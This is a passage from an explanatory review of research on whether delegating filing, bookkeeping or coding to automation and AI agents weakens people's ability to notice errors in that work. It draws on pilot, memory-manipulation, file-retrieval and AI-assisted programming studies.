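Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. The pilots nearly always said aloud that something was wrong, but they didn't always investigate. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When a heading indicator drifted, six didn't compare it with the others. Even people who still notice oddities can lose the habit of following them up. A consultant, for example, could pause at an odd fee in her spreadsheet and move on without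 opening the original proposal.

During ordinary flying, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they closely follow what the computer does. If they are right, people lose less skill from delegating a task than from no longer paying attention to it.

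But this was a single test of 16 people. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had declined. Pilots who are easily distracted may also have been weaker navigators from the start. Those who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the three failures no better than the rest, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

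### How far the results apply to files

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes to react. A misfiled contract can wait for months, so the slow recoveries that Endsley and her colleagues measured would hardly matter to its owner. The owner needs a reason to start looking, and a folder often gives less sign of a problem than a cockpit does.

Gawron's review includes a 1968 experiment in which pilots missed fewer simulated autopilot failures when the effects were easier to see. They missed 5 of 216 failures when the autopilot made the aircraft drift, but 39 of 216 when it simply stopped working. Even an aircraft whose autopilot has stopped working eventually leaves its path, whereas a misfiled contract may give no visible sign of the error.

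Faults were also far more common in the laboratory. Kessel and Wickens's participants encountered one about every 30 seconds and knew that more were coming. If 1% of the agent's files contained an error, the consultant would have to open an average of 100 files to find one, even if she recognized every error. Gawron reports that people detected fewer failures as automation became more reliable. Experiments with frequent faults therefore probably overstate how well an owner would stay alert while checking a good agent's work.

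Training also makes the comparison harder. Pilots learn to fly to a set standard and must pass tests, and Casner and colleagues stress that their findings on retention assume this early mastery. The consultant never had to master her own filing. She may have less skill to lose than a pilot, but there is also no agreed level that practice could bring her back to. She has done the work for years, though, which is the advantage the former steerers had over people who had only watched. That experience should help her most with recurring jobs like the monthly ledger, because she knows from past months what a normal one looks like, and least with a contract whose correct place depends on one fact.

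## Experiments on remembering what a computer stores

A stored file stays still, unlike the processes people monitor in a cockpit or control room, and its owner can read it at any time. Noticing a change therefore depends largely on remembering what was there before. Psychologists study this as part of cognitive offloading, which is using something outside the head, such as a file or a device, to reduce mental work. In the experiments closest to checking a tidied folder, people stored a list of words in a computer file and researchers secretly changed the list.

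### A word added to the list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three such experiments with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first, 72 students each heard a recording of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. The researcher then switched off the student's screen for 30 seconds while the student counted backwards by sevens. When the screen came back on, the student could consult the file while writing down the words on paper and rating, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that each word had been in the recording.

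Students did this four times, with a new list each time. The file came back unchanged after the first three lists, which gave them reason to trust it. During the fourth count, the researcher typed an extra word into the file from another computer, at the top of the list for half the students and in the middle for the rest. The lists varied in length, so one more word wouldn't stand out.

All 72 students copied out the extra word, though 19 of them reported zero confidence that it was genuine. Mean confidence in the word was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first. For the genuine words on that list, it was 89%. Part of the difference between the two positions seems unrelated to the change, because students were also less sure of genuine words at the top of a list.

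The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out about the experiment, about any of the lists, and finally about the last list. Even at the last question, 86% of the students with the extra word in the middle showed no knowledge of the change, as did 56% of those with it at the top. The researchers then told everyone that the last list might include an added word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% of the middle group and 53% of the top group chose correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. The rest picked a word they had heard and typed themselves.

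Students might copy out a whole list from habit, so the third experiment had 120 students judge the words one at a time, with the file still available. They accepted the extra word about 78% of the time, compared with 98% for genuine words, and its position made no clear difference. Since they had to judge every word, *a*, the chance of looking at an error, was close to 1, which puts *k*, the chance of recognizing it, at only about 0.22. Too much trust in the file doesn't fully explain this, because even when told that the researchers might have added a word, only 18% of the middle group and 27% of the top group could identify it.

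### When the added word becomes a memory

Risko and colleagues also tested whether the extra word would stay in people's memories once the file was gone. In the second experiment, 40 students went through the same procedure, always with the extra word in the middle. All of them copied it out, with a mean confidence of 50%. They then counted backwards again and took a surprise test. Without the file, they judged whether each word had been on the recording of the last list. The third experiment ended with the same test.

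| Words in the surprise test | Judged to be from the last list, second experiment | Judged to be from the last list, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine words from the last list | 66% | 70% |
| The extra word | 60% | 48% |
| Words from the third list | 40% | 35% |
| Words from the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New words | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, the students' answers for the extra word did not differ significantly from those for genuine words. In the third, they could tell the extra word from genuine ones to some extent, but still accepted it far more often than a new word. The extra word was bound to feel familiar, because they had seen it in their file a minute or so earlier and, in the second experiment, had also written it down, but they were mistaken about where they knew it from.

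The same could happen to somebody who checks an agent's work. If the consultant looks through client A's folder and doesn't notice that the contract there belongs to another client, she may later remember it as client A's contract. Missing the error once would then make her less likely to catch it next time. The effect might be weaker for her than for the students, who thought they had written everything in the file, because she knows that an agent did the filing.

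### Why typing the list didn't protect it

These results cast doubt on the claim that people can check their files because they handled them. The students had typed every word themselves and saw the file again less than a minute after finishing. If people miss most additions to a record they have just made by hand, an owner who stops making her records by hand may lose little of her ability to check them.

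However, Risko and colleagues did not test a comparison group whose lists someone else had typed. Such a group might have done even worse, so the experiments can't show whether delegation weakens checking. Typing dictated words also involves no decisions, so it is closer to reading than to the work that helped memory in studies of the generation effect. When the consultant files a contract, she has to work out whose it is, and she may remember her reason. The results therefore count against the idea that handling a file is enough to remember it, but not against the idea that making decisions about it helps.

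The words were also unrelated, so an added word could not look out of place. A contract, by contrast, has a date, a fee and the names of the parties, any of which might look odd to its owner. Risko and colleagues suspected that "apple" would stand out in a list of words about sleep, but they expected people to accept a word that suited the theme. The consultant's misfiled contract is more like the word that suits the theme, because it looks like any other contract in the folder.

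The consultant might be more careful than the students, because she could lose a client and they had nothing to lose by copying out one word too many. But she may not look at a file for months. Risko and colleagues thought that people would be even more vulnerable after such delays, but they didn't test this. They also didn't remove or alter any words, so we can learn little from the experiments about deleted notes or a changed fee.

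### When people have reason to doubt the file

The students had no reason to expect tampering. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tested what happens when people do expect it. In their first experiment, 94% of the 32 students accepted the extra word in the fourth list. When the researchers then told them which word had been added and asked whether they had noticed, only 19% said yes. When the researchers added a word to the fifth list, acceptance fell to 72%.

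Practice alone might have caused that drop, so the second experiment included a comparison group. The 160 participants, recruited online, were asked to write down only the words they thought the researchers had originally shown them. The share writing down an extra word fell from 78% to 41% among those who learned of the first change, and from 65% to 58% among those who didn't. These participants were adults from outside the university's student pool, so the basic finding isn't limited to psychology students.

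After the warning, people still wrote down a genuine neighbouring word about as often as before (90% of the time, compared with 93%), so they weren't rejecting the file wholesale. But two in five still accepted the extra word from a file they knew the researchers had altered a few minutes earlier. A general notice that an AI agent can make mistakes is vaguer than this warning and would probably have a smaller effect. An owner who discovers a specific error is in much the same position as the warned participants, but owners rarely discover silent errors.

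In the third experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half of another 160 online participants before the fourth list that they wouldn't get their file back. Everyone got it back, with a word added. Of those told they wouldn't get the file, 44% wrote down the added word, compared with 66% of the others. When the researchers asked everyone to pick out the added word, 75% of the first group and 54% of the second chose correctly.

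This is the best evidence in these experiments that people check a record better when they have tried to remember its contents. Both groups typed their lists the same way and differed only in what they expected. But Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the unexpected return of the file may have made people suspicious. Even the 54% who noticed the extra word is far above the 18% to 28% of Risko's students who did so when it was in the middle of the list, as it was here. That may be because the online participants saw the words instead of hearing them, and had ten seconds to look over the finished list. Results vary so much between similar experiments that no single figure can serve as an estimate of how many errors a file owner would miss.

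In both online experiments, the people who rejected the extra word had also left out more genuine words on earlier lists. In the second experiment, they had written down 80% of the genuine words before any tampering, compared with 93% for everyone else. Some of them may have caught the change because they were stricter about every word. A consultant who checked files that strictly would also spend time investigating ones that the agent had put in the right place.

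### Does saving something make people forget it?

Risko and colleagues based part of their explanation on a much-cited study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), which reported that people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep but remember better where to find it. If both findings hold, an owner who files her own documents may forget what they contain but remember which folder they are in. If an agent picks the folder, she may not know where they are either.

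The study has a poor reputation for replication, though the best-known failures concern a different claim. In one of its four experiments, people who had answered hard trivia questions were then slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as if the questions had made them think of the internet. A large replication project led by Camerer repeated that experiment in 2018 and found no significant effect. FORRT's database entry *Google Effects on Memory* gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 for both rounds together. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, tried a design closer to the original, and his data were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Neither project tested memory for saved information. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven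 Frontier*, cite the failures as a reason not to treat the study's memory finding as evidence, without separating the two claims.

The memory finding has a mixed record. According to the American broadcaster KQED, many researchers said they hadn't found better memory for deleted information than for saved information. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found this effect in 2021, but only among people who had seen in a practice round that saving worked reliably. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) also found that people recalled more of the trivia statements they believed the computer had erased. It found no significant overall difference between recall of statements and recall of folders, which weakens the idea that people remember locations especially well. *Digital amnesia* (2026) reports that people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them substantially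 less well than people who only looked.

Forgetting what is in a file can also be useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments by Storm and Stone (2015), in which students opened two files, each with a list of ten nouns. They remembered the second list better if they had saved the first file before studying the second. In a second experiment, with 48 students, the benefit disappeared when they thought saving might not work. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) found that saving also helped with other demanding tasks. People who trust an agent to look after finished projects might similarly have more attention for current ones. That would make sense for files that nobody needs to check, but less so for a contract that is still in force.

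How much people forget also depends on what they expect to need. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked students to copy arrangements of everyday objects from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. The students could memorize several objects at each look or keep looking back. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. Those students looked back less and worked more slowly, but later remembered the arrangements better.

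In the third experiment, the researchers made half of the 172 students copy one object per look, so that they had to rely on the screen as much as possible. They also warned half of each group that a memory test would follow. In that test, students had to rebuild the arrangements of 12 objects from a mixture of old and new pictures.

| Group | Seconds to copy an arrangement | Correct objects, out of 12 | Correct objects in the correct place, out of 12 |
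|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, no warning | 42.6 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Free to choose, warned | 45.4 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| One object per look, no warning | 35.4 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| One object per look, warned | 45.4 | 9.3 | 4.2 |

The students who copied one object at a time remembered few of the positions unless they had been warned. Those who had been warned did about as well on positions as the students who could choose, though they still recognized somewhat fewer objects. Relying on a tool therefore doesn't have to ruin memory. But in Grinschgl and colleagues' data, the warned students also took ten seconds longer over each arrangement, which cancelled out all the time saved by copying one object at a time.

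A consultant who knows she will have to audit her files might put similar extra time and effort into remembering them. However, the students had to look at every object and put it in place themselves, whatever the researchers had told them. If an agent files a contract and the consultant never opens it, knowing about the audit won't help her remember whose contract it is.

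## Studies of people finding files in their own and others' folders

The memory experiments used word lists and pictures that meant little to participants. Researchers in personal information management, the study of how people keep and find their own documents, have watched people look for particular files on their own computers. These studies come closest to testing what an agent's user knows about her data, although they involve finding files rather than checking them.

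### Finding files in one's own folders

In *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation* (2010), Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues asked 296 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Sheffield, to find files they had recently opened. The researchers printed each person's list of recent documents, then filmed the screen while the person clicked through folders to each file.

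Participants reached 94% of the 1,131 files, in 15 seconds on average. In 79% of attempts they went straight to the file, so they evidently remembered where it was. In another 15% they opened at least one wrong folder first. They failed in the remaining 6%, and in about a third of those failures they didn't look for the file because they said at the outset that they didn't remember its location. Participants had created the folders themselves in 88% of the retrievals, rather than using default ones such as My Documents.

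The people in Bergman and colleagues' study had a good mental model of the files they were currently using. The researchers chose recent files because people mostly reopen those, and they did not establish how quickly people forget where older files are. Jones, Wenning and Bruce (2014), in *How Do People Re-find Files, Emails and Web Pages?*, tested a somewhat longer gap. Seventeen people picked out files they had viewed in the past week and wrote down why they might need each one again. Two to four weeks later, the researchers read them some of those reasons and asked them to find the files. The participants found 93% of them, but the test included only files that they had rated as at least 75% likely to be needed within a year. Much of a consultant's archive from six years of work would not have qualified for either study.

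Folder structure also affected retrieval time. In the 2010 data, each extra level of folders added about 2.2 seconds, and each extra item in the folders along the way added about 0.1 seconds. By the researchers' formula, finding a file takes about 14 seconds if it is three levels down in folders of 20 items each, and about 18 seconds if it is one level down in a folder of 100. The formula is a rough guide, since it accounts for only 22% of the variation in retrieval times. Still, an agent that split up an overgrown folder might help the folder's owner find files faster, even though she hadn't sorted them herself.

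### Folders that someone else made

People who work together can keep their files in a common store that the group manages, or email copies to one another and each file their own. *Shared files* (Bergman, Whittaker and Falk, 2014) compared the two methods by asking 275 people to find 860 of their own shared files. Participants failed to find 22% of the files that a group managed and 13% of those they managed personally.

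The difference was much larger when the researchers compared folders by who had made them. People failed to find files less than a fifth as often in folders they had made themselves as in folders others had made for the group, and 65% less often than in default folders.

When an agent invents a folder system, its user is in much the same position as someone looking through a colleague's folders. A consultant, for example, might know that a contract exists but not which folder the agent put it in.

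A follow-up with a very different population, *The scalability of different file-sharing methods* (2020), had 289 people look for 1,557 shared files and again found about twice as many failures when a group managed them. *Factors hindering shared files retrieval* (2020) reports which conditions made the files harder to find:

- a large collection
- several versions of the same file
- a large team sharing it
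- a long time since the person last opened it
- a location deep in the folders
- a lot of daily email.

Large collections, multiple versions and heavy workloads impaired retrieval more in group folders than in personal ones. If folders made by an agent are like folders made by colleagues, delegation would impair retrieval most for busy people with thousands of files and many versions, who also have the most reason to delegate.

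They may not be alike, though, and making a folder may not even be what helped. The researchers didn't assign files to folders at random, because people had already decided where to keep them. People may have made folders for the documents that mattered to them and left the rest in Downloads. They would then find the filed documents more easily even if filing had taught them nothing. A file in a group folder is also more likely to be someone else's work, and the person looking for it may have opened it only once.

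A comparison of failure rates across the studies suggests that familiarity could matter a good deal:

| Files people looked for | Source | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened files on their own computers | Bergman and colleagues, 2010 | 6% |
| Files they had viewed some weeks earlier and expected to need | Jones and colleagues, 2014 | 7% |
| Shared files they managed personally | Bergman and colleagues, 2014 | 13% |
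| Shared files that a group managed | Bergman and colleagues, 2014 | 22% |

People failed to find shared files that they managed personally about twice as often as recently opened files, although they were in charge of the filing in both cases. Familiarity may not be the whole reason, because the participants and methods differed. But it might also explain the gap between personal and group management, which is proportionally no larger. It would less easily explain a fivefold difference between people's own folders and other people's. *Let's get personal*, a trial of an add-on that prompted people to file their documents, also found better retrieval from folders they had made themselves.

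To settle this, researchers would have to take files that are equally important to their owner and randomly assign either the owner or someone else to file each one. They could also test agents separately from colleagues, because a group folder usually reflects several people's habits, whereas an agent can apply one scheme throughout or follow the owner's existing one.

### What people use folders for besides storage

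When Jones and colleagues asked 14 people in 2005 why they made folders, all of them first said it was to find their files again, but the folders also served other purposes. One woman used hers to plan her wedding. Her wedding folder started with six subfolders and more than 30 loose files. About three months later it held only four loose files, and many of the subfolders stood for decisions she had to make, such as the invitations, dress, reception and cake. She said that looking at them helped her see what she still had to do.

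Eleven of the 14 participants had project folders in which at least three quarters of the subfolders stood for parts of the project. Jones and colleagues describe such folders as a record of how a person's understanding of a project develops, and as a rough plan for finishing it. One man copied the folder of an old project, deleted most of the files and used the remaining structure as a guide for the next project.

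The owner of the wedding folders had stored part of his knowledge in them so that he wouldn't have to work it out again. If an agent moved everything from those folders into "Documents" and "Photos", every file would be intact and still match its hash. But the owner would lose the folders' list of decisions, which was both his plan and a record to check against.

The interviews don't show whether people gained their understanding by making the folders. The woman presumably learned about wedding dresses by looking at them, and her folders may only have recorded what she had learned. If so, an agent could make the same folders for her without leaving her much less informed, provided it knew what she was deciding.

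The agent would also have to choose a scheme that makes sense to the consultant. In *How helpful is it to organize personal information by activity?* (2025), people had more confidence in organizing by activity than in other imposed schemes, but they didn't prefer it to organizing as they liked. When free to choose, most still grouped things by activity at the top level. Anthropic's example of a tidied desktop sorts items largely by kind. The consultant could instead tell the agent to sort by client and project, which would probably fit better with what she already knows.

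### People who pile and search

Many people do little filing and leave most things in a few places. Researchers call them "pilers", as opposed to "filers". Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, found office workers with hundreds of messages in their inboxes, including unfinished tasks and documents they had only partly read. If pilers find their things as well as filers do, filing may not give people much useful knowledge.

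*Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011), by Whittaker and colleagues at IBM, recorded more than 85,000 attempts by 345 long-term users to find old emails. People who had built complex sets of folders relied on them but weren't more successful at finding messages, though the researchers had expected them to be. They were also marginally slower, according to iTnews' *IBM says email filing a waste of time* (2011). Lifehacker reported that finding a message through folders took 58 seconds on average, compared with 17 for a search.

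This is a serious objection to the idea that people learn where things are by sorting them, but it is weaker for files than for email. People can search for an email by its sender, date and usually its subject, while a file called "scan_0047" may have nothing useful to search for. People seem to adjust to this difference. In the 2014 study by Jones, Wenning and Bruce, participants searched first for 42% of emails but only 6% of files. They went to a folder first for 84% of files.

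Other studies also found that most people search for a file only after forgetting where they put it. In *Why do some people search for their files much more than others?* (Bergman, Israeli and Benn, 2021), 65 people estimated how often they searched instead of going through folders. Their estimates averaged 15% of retrievals, but seven heavy searchers averaged 51% and everyone else 10%. Four earlier studies, with 1,252 people in total, found a similar minority of heavy searchers. The heavy searchers also remembered the words of a story better, which may help them think of a phrase that finds the right document.

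Someone who finds files mainly by searching relies less on knowing where they are, so an agent that rearranges her folders does her less harm. If the consultant works this way, she might remember a contract's wording well enough to notice that someone had changed it, but have little idea which folder it belonged in. But most people use their memory of where files are, and an agent could make that memory out of date in an afternoon.

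Even the way people organise their own files can be a poor standard for judging how an agent organises them. For *Files of a Feather Flock Together?*, Brackenbury, Harrison and colleagues (2021) analysed the cloud storage of 50 people and asked them about pairs of their files. Files that the owners considered similar were often stored in distant folders, including in accounts with many carefully nested folders. If an agent gathers one client's contracts from three distant folders, the result may be better than the owner's arrangement, even though it will differ from what the owner remembers.

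### When software suggests the folders

Most research on automatic filing has examined how well the software files things, not what its users know afterwards. *Design and in-situ evaluation of a mixed-initiative approach to information organization* (Haraty, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is an exception. The researchers gave 34 workers a program that grouped their emails by project and suggested each group to them. Users could edit a suggestion, ignore it or make a group of their own. An earlier draft, *Design and In-Situ Evaluation of a Mixed-initiative Approach to Organizing Emails*, reports that participants made 120 groups by hand and 94 from suggestions. Later in the same session, the researchers asked participants to write down the names of their groups from memory. They found no sign that people remembered the suggested groups less well. The suggestions also reminded some people of projects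 they had forgotten to include.

That is the most direct evidence in this literature against the worry about delegation, but it is limited. Each session lasted 35 to 70 minutes, so people had just seen the groups, and they had to recall only the groups' names, not their contents.

Their edits suggest that they knew less about the contents. They changed 78 of the 94 suggested groups, adding or removing people in all 78 but changing the conversations in only eight, because going through that list took longer. When a suggestion included a set of irrelevant conversations, participants often ignored the whole suggestion. Similarly, the consultant might correct an agent's proposed folder names and remember them well, but never look at which contracts the folders contain. The draft also reports that people who used suggestions then put less effort into organizing, which would matter more over months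 than in a single session.

Software can also show people files they had forgotten. Brackenbury et al. (2021) built KondoCloud, a file browser that suggests repeating a user's action on similar files. In a trial, 59 people spent half an hour tidying a simulated copy of their own Google Drive, and 36 of them saw suggestions. Of the suggested deletions they accepted, 26% involved a similar file in a different folder, compared with only 4% of the suggested deletions they carried out by hand. An owner who reads an agent's proposals one at a time may likewise learn about files she would not have found on her own.

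KondoCloud also made many poor suggestions. Of its 1,561 suggested moves, 683 would have moved a file to a higher level, out of the subfolders. Participants accepted two of these and carried out another 13 by hand. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the suggestions, so the low number may not reflect careful checking. KondoCloud doesn't move a file until the user accepts the suggestion, so missing a bad one does no harm. If an agent had already moved the file, a user who didn't notice would leave the mistake in place.

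The newest filing agents do more of the filing themselves. *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026) describes one that files research papers in a user's existing folders. It reads each folder's contents because people often use names that don't describe a topic, such as "3D" or "To Read". An agent like this could spare users from learning a new system because it keeps their own, but they would no longer decide where each paper goes.

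*Librarian Agents* (2026) has AI models build the folders, then tests how well an AI can answer questions from them. On 435 questions about 49 collections, the answering AI got 55.9% right with the original folders and 57.7% after the researchers flattened them, though it had to process about 50% more text to find its way around. When the researchers instead shuffled files among the folders, accuracy fell to 51.7%, so misplaced files were worse for the AI than having no folder structure. These results may not hold for people, and an owner may not be able to find her way around a folder system that suits an AI. She may not mind if the agent also fetches her files, but she will then rarely open the folders, where she might have noticed a mistake.

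### Finding a file and noticing a mistake

Researchers who tested how well people could find their files told participants which files to look for. In the 2010 study, participants read each file's name from a printout of files they had recently opened, so they never had to remember that a file existed. A person checking an agent's work has no such list, so the consultant would have to remember her deleted interview notes unprompted.

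A person can find a file and still miss an error. If they look for a client's report and open the wrong version, a retrieval study might count that as a success, and so might they. They can also know where a fee spreadsheet is without knowing that a figure in it has changed.

Memory for locations helps most with the misfiled contract. If she looks for it in the folder of the client it belongs to, she will find it missing and have a reason to ask what the agent did. If she searches for the holding company's name instead, the contract comes up straight away despite being misfiled, and she can read the clause she needs without ever seeing that it is in client A's folder.

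Going through folders reveals an error only when somebody needs the affected file. The owner also has to recognize that a missing file may be the agent's error. Participants in the 2010 study failed to go straight to the file in 21% of attempts, even though they had opened it recently and had usually made the folder themselves. Someone who is used to looking in the wrong place first may blame her own memory when a contract is missing, and keep looking for it without suspecting the agent.

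## Experiments comparing doing the work with delegating it

People in the retrieval studies chose what to put in folders, so they may have found those files more easily for reasons unrelated to the filing. To learn whether doing the work helps, researchers have to assign who does it. Several groups have done this with computer code by having people write programs themselves or get them from an AI, then testing what they knew about the result.

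### Searching for planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a crossover experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small program alone, produced another with an AI chat model, and only read the description of a third. The three tasks were to remove the line break at the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

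Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorize anything. Their programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program they had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the task they had only read about. An error might reverse a condition or add one to a number, for example. Participants searched for the errors by reading the code, with the task description in front of them.

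| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated search time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Marks placed on correct code | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

This experiment is almost a direct test of the claim that delegation weakens checking. The same people did some of the work and delegated some, and the researchers measured whether they caught errors, which is what matters in an audit. Complacency can explain little of the difference because everyone was looking for errors. In the formula for missed errors, *a* was close to 1 and the detection rates are estimates of *k*. At these rates, if the consultant checked everything, she would miss 2.3 of 20 errors in work she had done herself and 4 of 20 in work she had done with an AI. If she looked at only 30% of the errors, she would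 miss 14.7 and 15.2, respectively.

However, the difference between people's own code and AI-assisted code is uncertain. The p-value for search time was .043, just under the usual threshold of .05, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 38% for people's own code. That test combined time and errors found into one measure, so it doesn't separately establish the drop from 88.5% to 80%. The evidence that AI-assisted code was easier to check than unseen code is much stronger. People evidently learned a good deal about the program by writing prompts and fitting the answers together.

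### What people remembered and what they worked out

Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those they caught in AI-assisted code. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that people caught roughly 52% of all planted errors from memory in their own code, but only 27% in AI-assisted code. They caught about another 36% and 53%, respectively, in other ways, presumably mostly by working out that something was wrong. Reasoning therefore made up for much of the difference in recall.

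Participants could reason from the code and the task description, which contained nearly everything they needed. The consultant can sometimes do the same, for example when the figures in a fee spreadsheet don't add up. But if she has forgotten who owns the holding company, she can't work it out from the contract. When an error depends on a private fact, forgetting could do more harm than it did in this experiment.

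The screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking that could also have made up for weaker understanding. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one of them called this "a problem for my future self". People had time to check the code more thoroughly before submitting it, because working with the AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds.

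That choice may have been sensible. Participants spent on average only half a minute longer searching the AI-assisted program, so the ten minutes they saved would cover the extra time for about 20 such searches. But they also missed more errors, and a single missed error can waste more than ten minutes.

Oertel and colleagues call this kind of weak understanding "cognitive debt", which a person has when they understand a system too poorly for the task at hand. The debt metaphor goes back to 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing, because it saves time now but takes up time later. Kosmyna and colleagues applied the term "cognitive debt" to people who wrote essays with ChatGPT and were less mentally engaged in the work. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its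 software.

Every month that the agent keeps the consultant's ledger, she falls further behind in understanding it, but she has to catch up only if she needs to check the entries. A programmer can usually catch up by studying the code, but the consultant may not be able to do so from her invoices, because none of them shows that the subcontractor has moved to another project.

### Why the result may not hold for agents

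The programs in the experiment were very short, and people searched them in the same session they made them. Some participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks. The effect of a delay is harder to guess, because after six months the consultant may have forgotten her own filing as thoroughly as the agent's, and having done it herself would no longer help.

The AI was also a small chat model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten trial attempts, it never solved the grades task from the description alone, so people using it had to find and correct its mistakes. With a capable agent, they would have less to do and might learn less. Oertel and colleagues add that a better model might also write code that is closer to what people expect and therefore easier to understand.

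The experimenter planted the errors after the code had passed its tests, so participants had already seen a working version. Similarly, the consultant has already seen the correct figure when an agent changes it in a spreadsheet she made. But when the agent files a new contract in the wrong place, she has never seen it filed correctly. Other researchers have tested whether people catch errors that are in an agent's work from the beginning.

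### Recognizing work that an agent did

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edited people's code directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group used the agent, which showed its changes for the student to accept or reject. The other group used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

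The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. The researchers then asked all participants questions about their own programs, showing them only the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
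| What would happen if this piece were different? | 74% | 75% |

When asked to pick their own code from two snippets, the agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet they could predict the effect of a change about as well as the chatbot users. They seem to have understood how the game behaved without knowing the details of the code, which an audit often depends on.

The agent users also had more to remember, since their program's main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users. The difference in understanding remained after the researchers controlled for how well each program worked, but they don't report controlling for program length. Everyone used some AI, so the experiment can't show how the agent users would compare with people working without it.

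The agent users did about as well as the other group at the next task, even though they knew the code less well. Both groups had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. A consultant could likewise work comfortably in folders that an agent has arranged well, and not notice how little she knows about their contents until she has to check them.

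### Learning to judge the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people's skill at judging programs in general, rather than their knowledge of one particular program. The study was connected with Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. After at most 35 minutes on the tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI.

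The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from these mistakes. Five of Oertel's participants similarly said that mistakes they had made while writing their code helped them later to see where an error might be.

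This result matters most for people like the assistant who has only ever reviewed an agent's ledger entries. It is weaker evidence about the consultant, because the participants had no existing skill with Trio to lose.

An hour-long session also can't show how skills develop over years. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with agents than with their chat assistant, because an agent requires even less of the user. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

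### Ways of using AI that preserved understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
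| Asked only about concepts and solved problems themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Delegating everything saved a few minutes compared with the approaches that preserved learning. Asking the AI to fix one problem after another was the slowest approach and the worst for learning. But the groups were very small, and the best score comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more able from the start.

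The other experiments show a similar pattern. In the AI condition of Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to find errors when more of their code came straight from the AI, or when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Among Balepur's agent users, those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. Both groups scored below the average chatbot user. The file-by-file reviewers had done better on an earlier test of programming knowledge, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers took this into account.

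AI explanations were associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but Balepur and colleagues found that the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%. Students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65%, while those who rephrased the requirements in programming terms averaged 74%, perhaps because they had to think about how the program would work before the agent wrote it.

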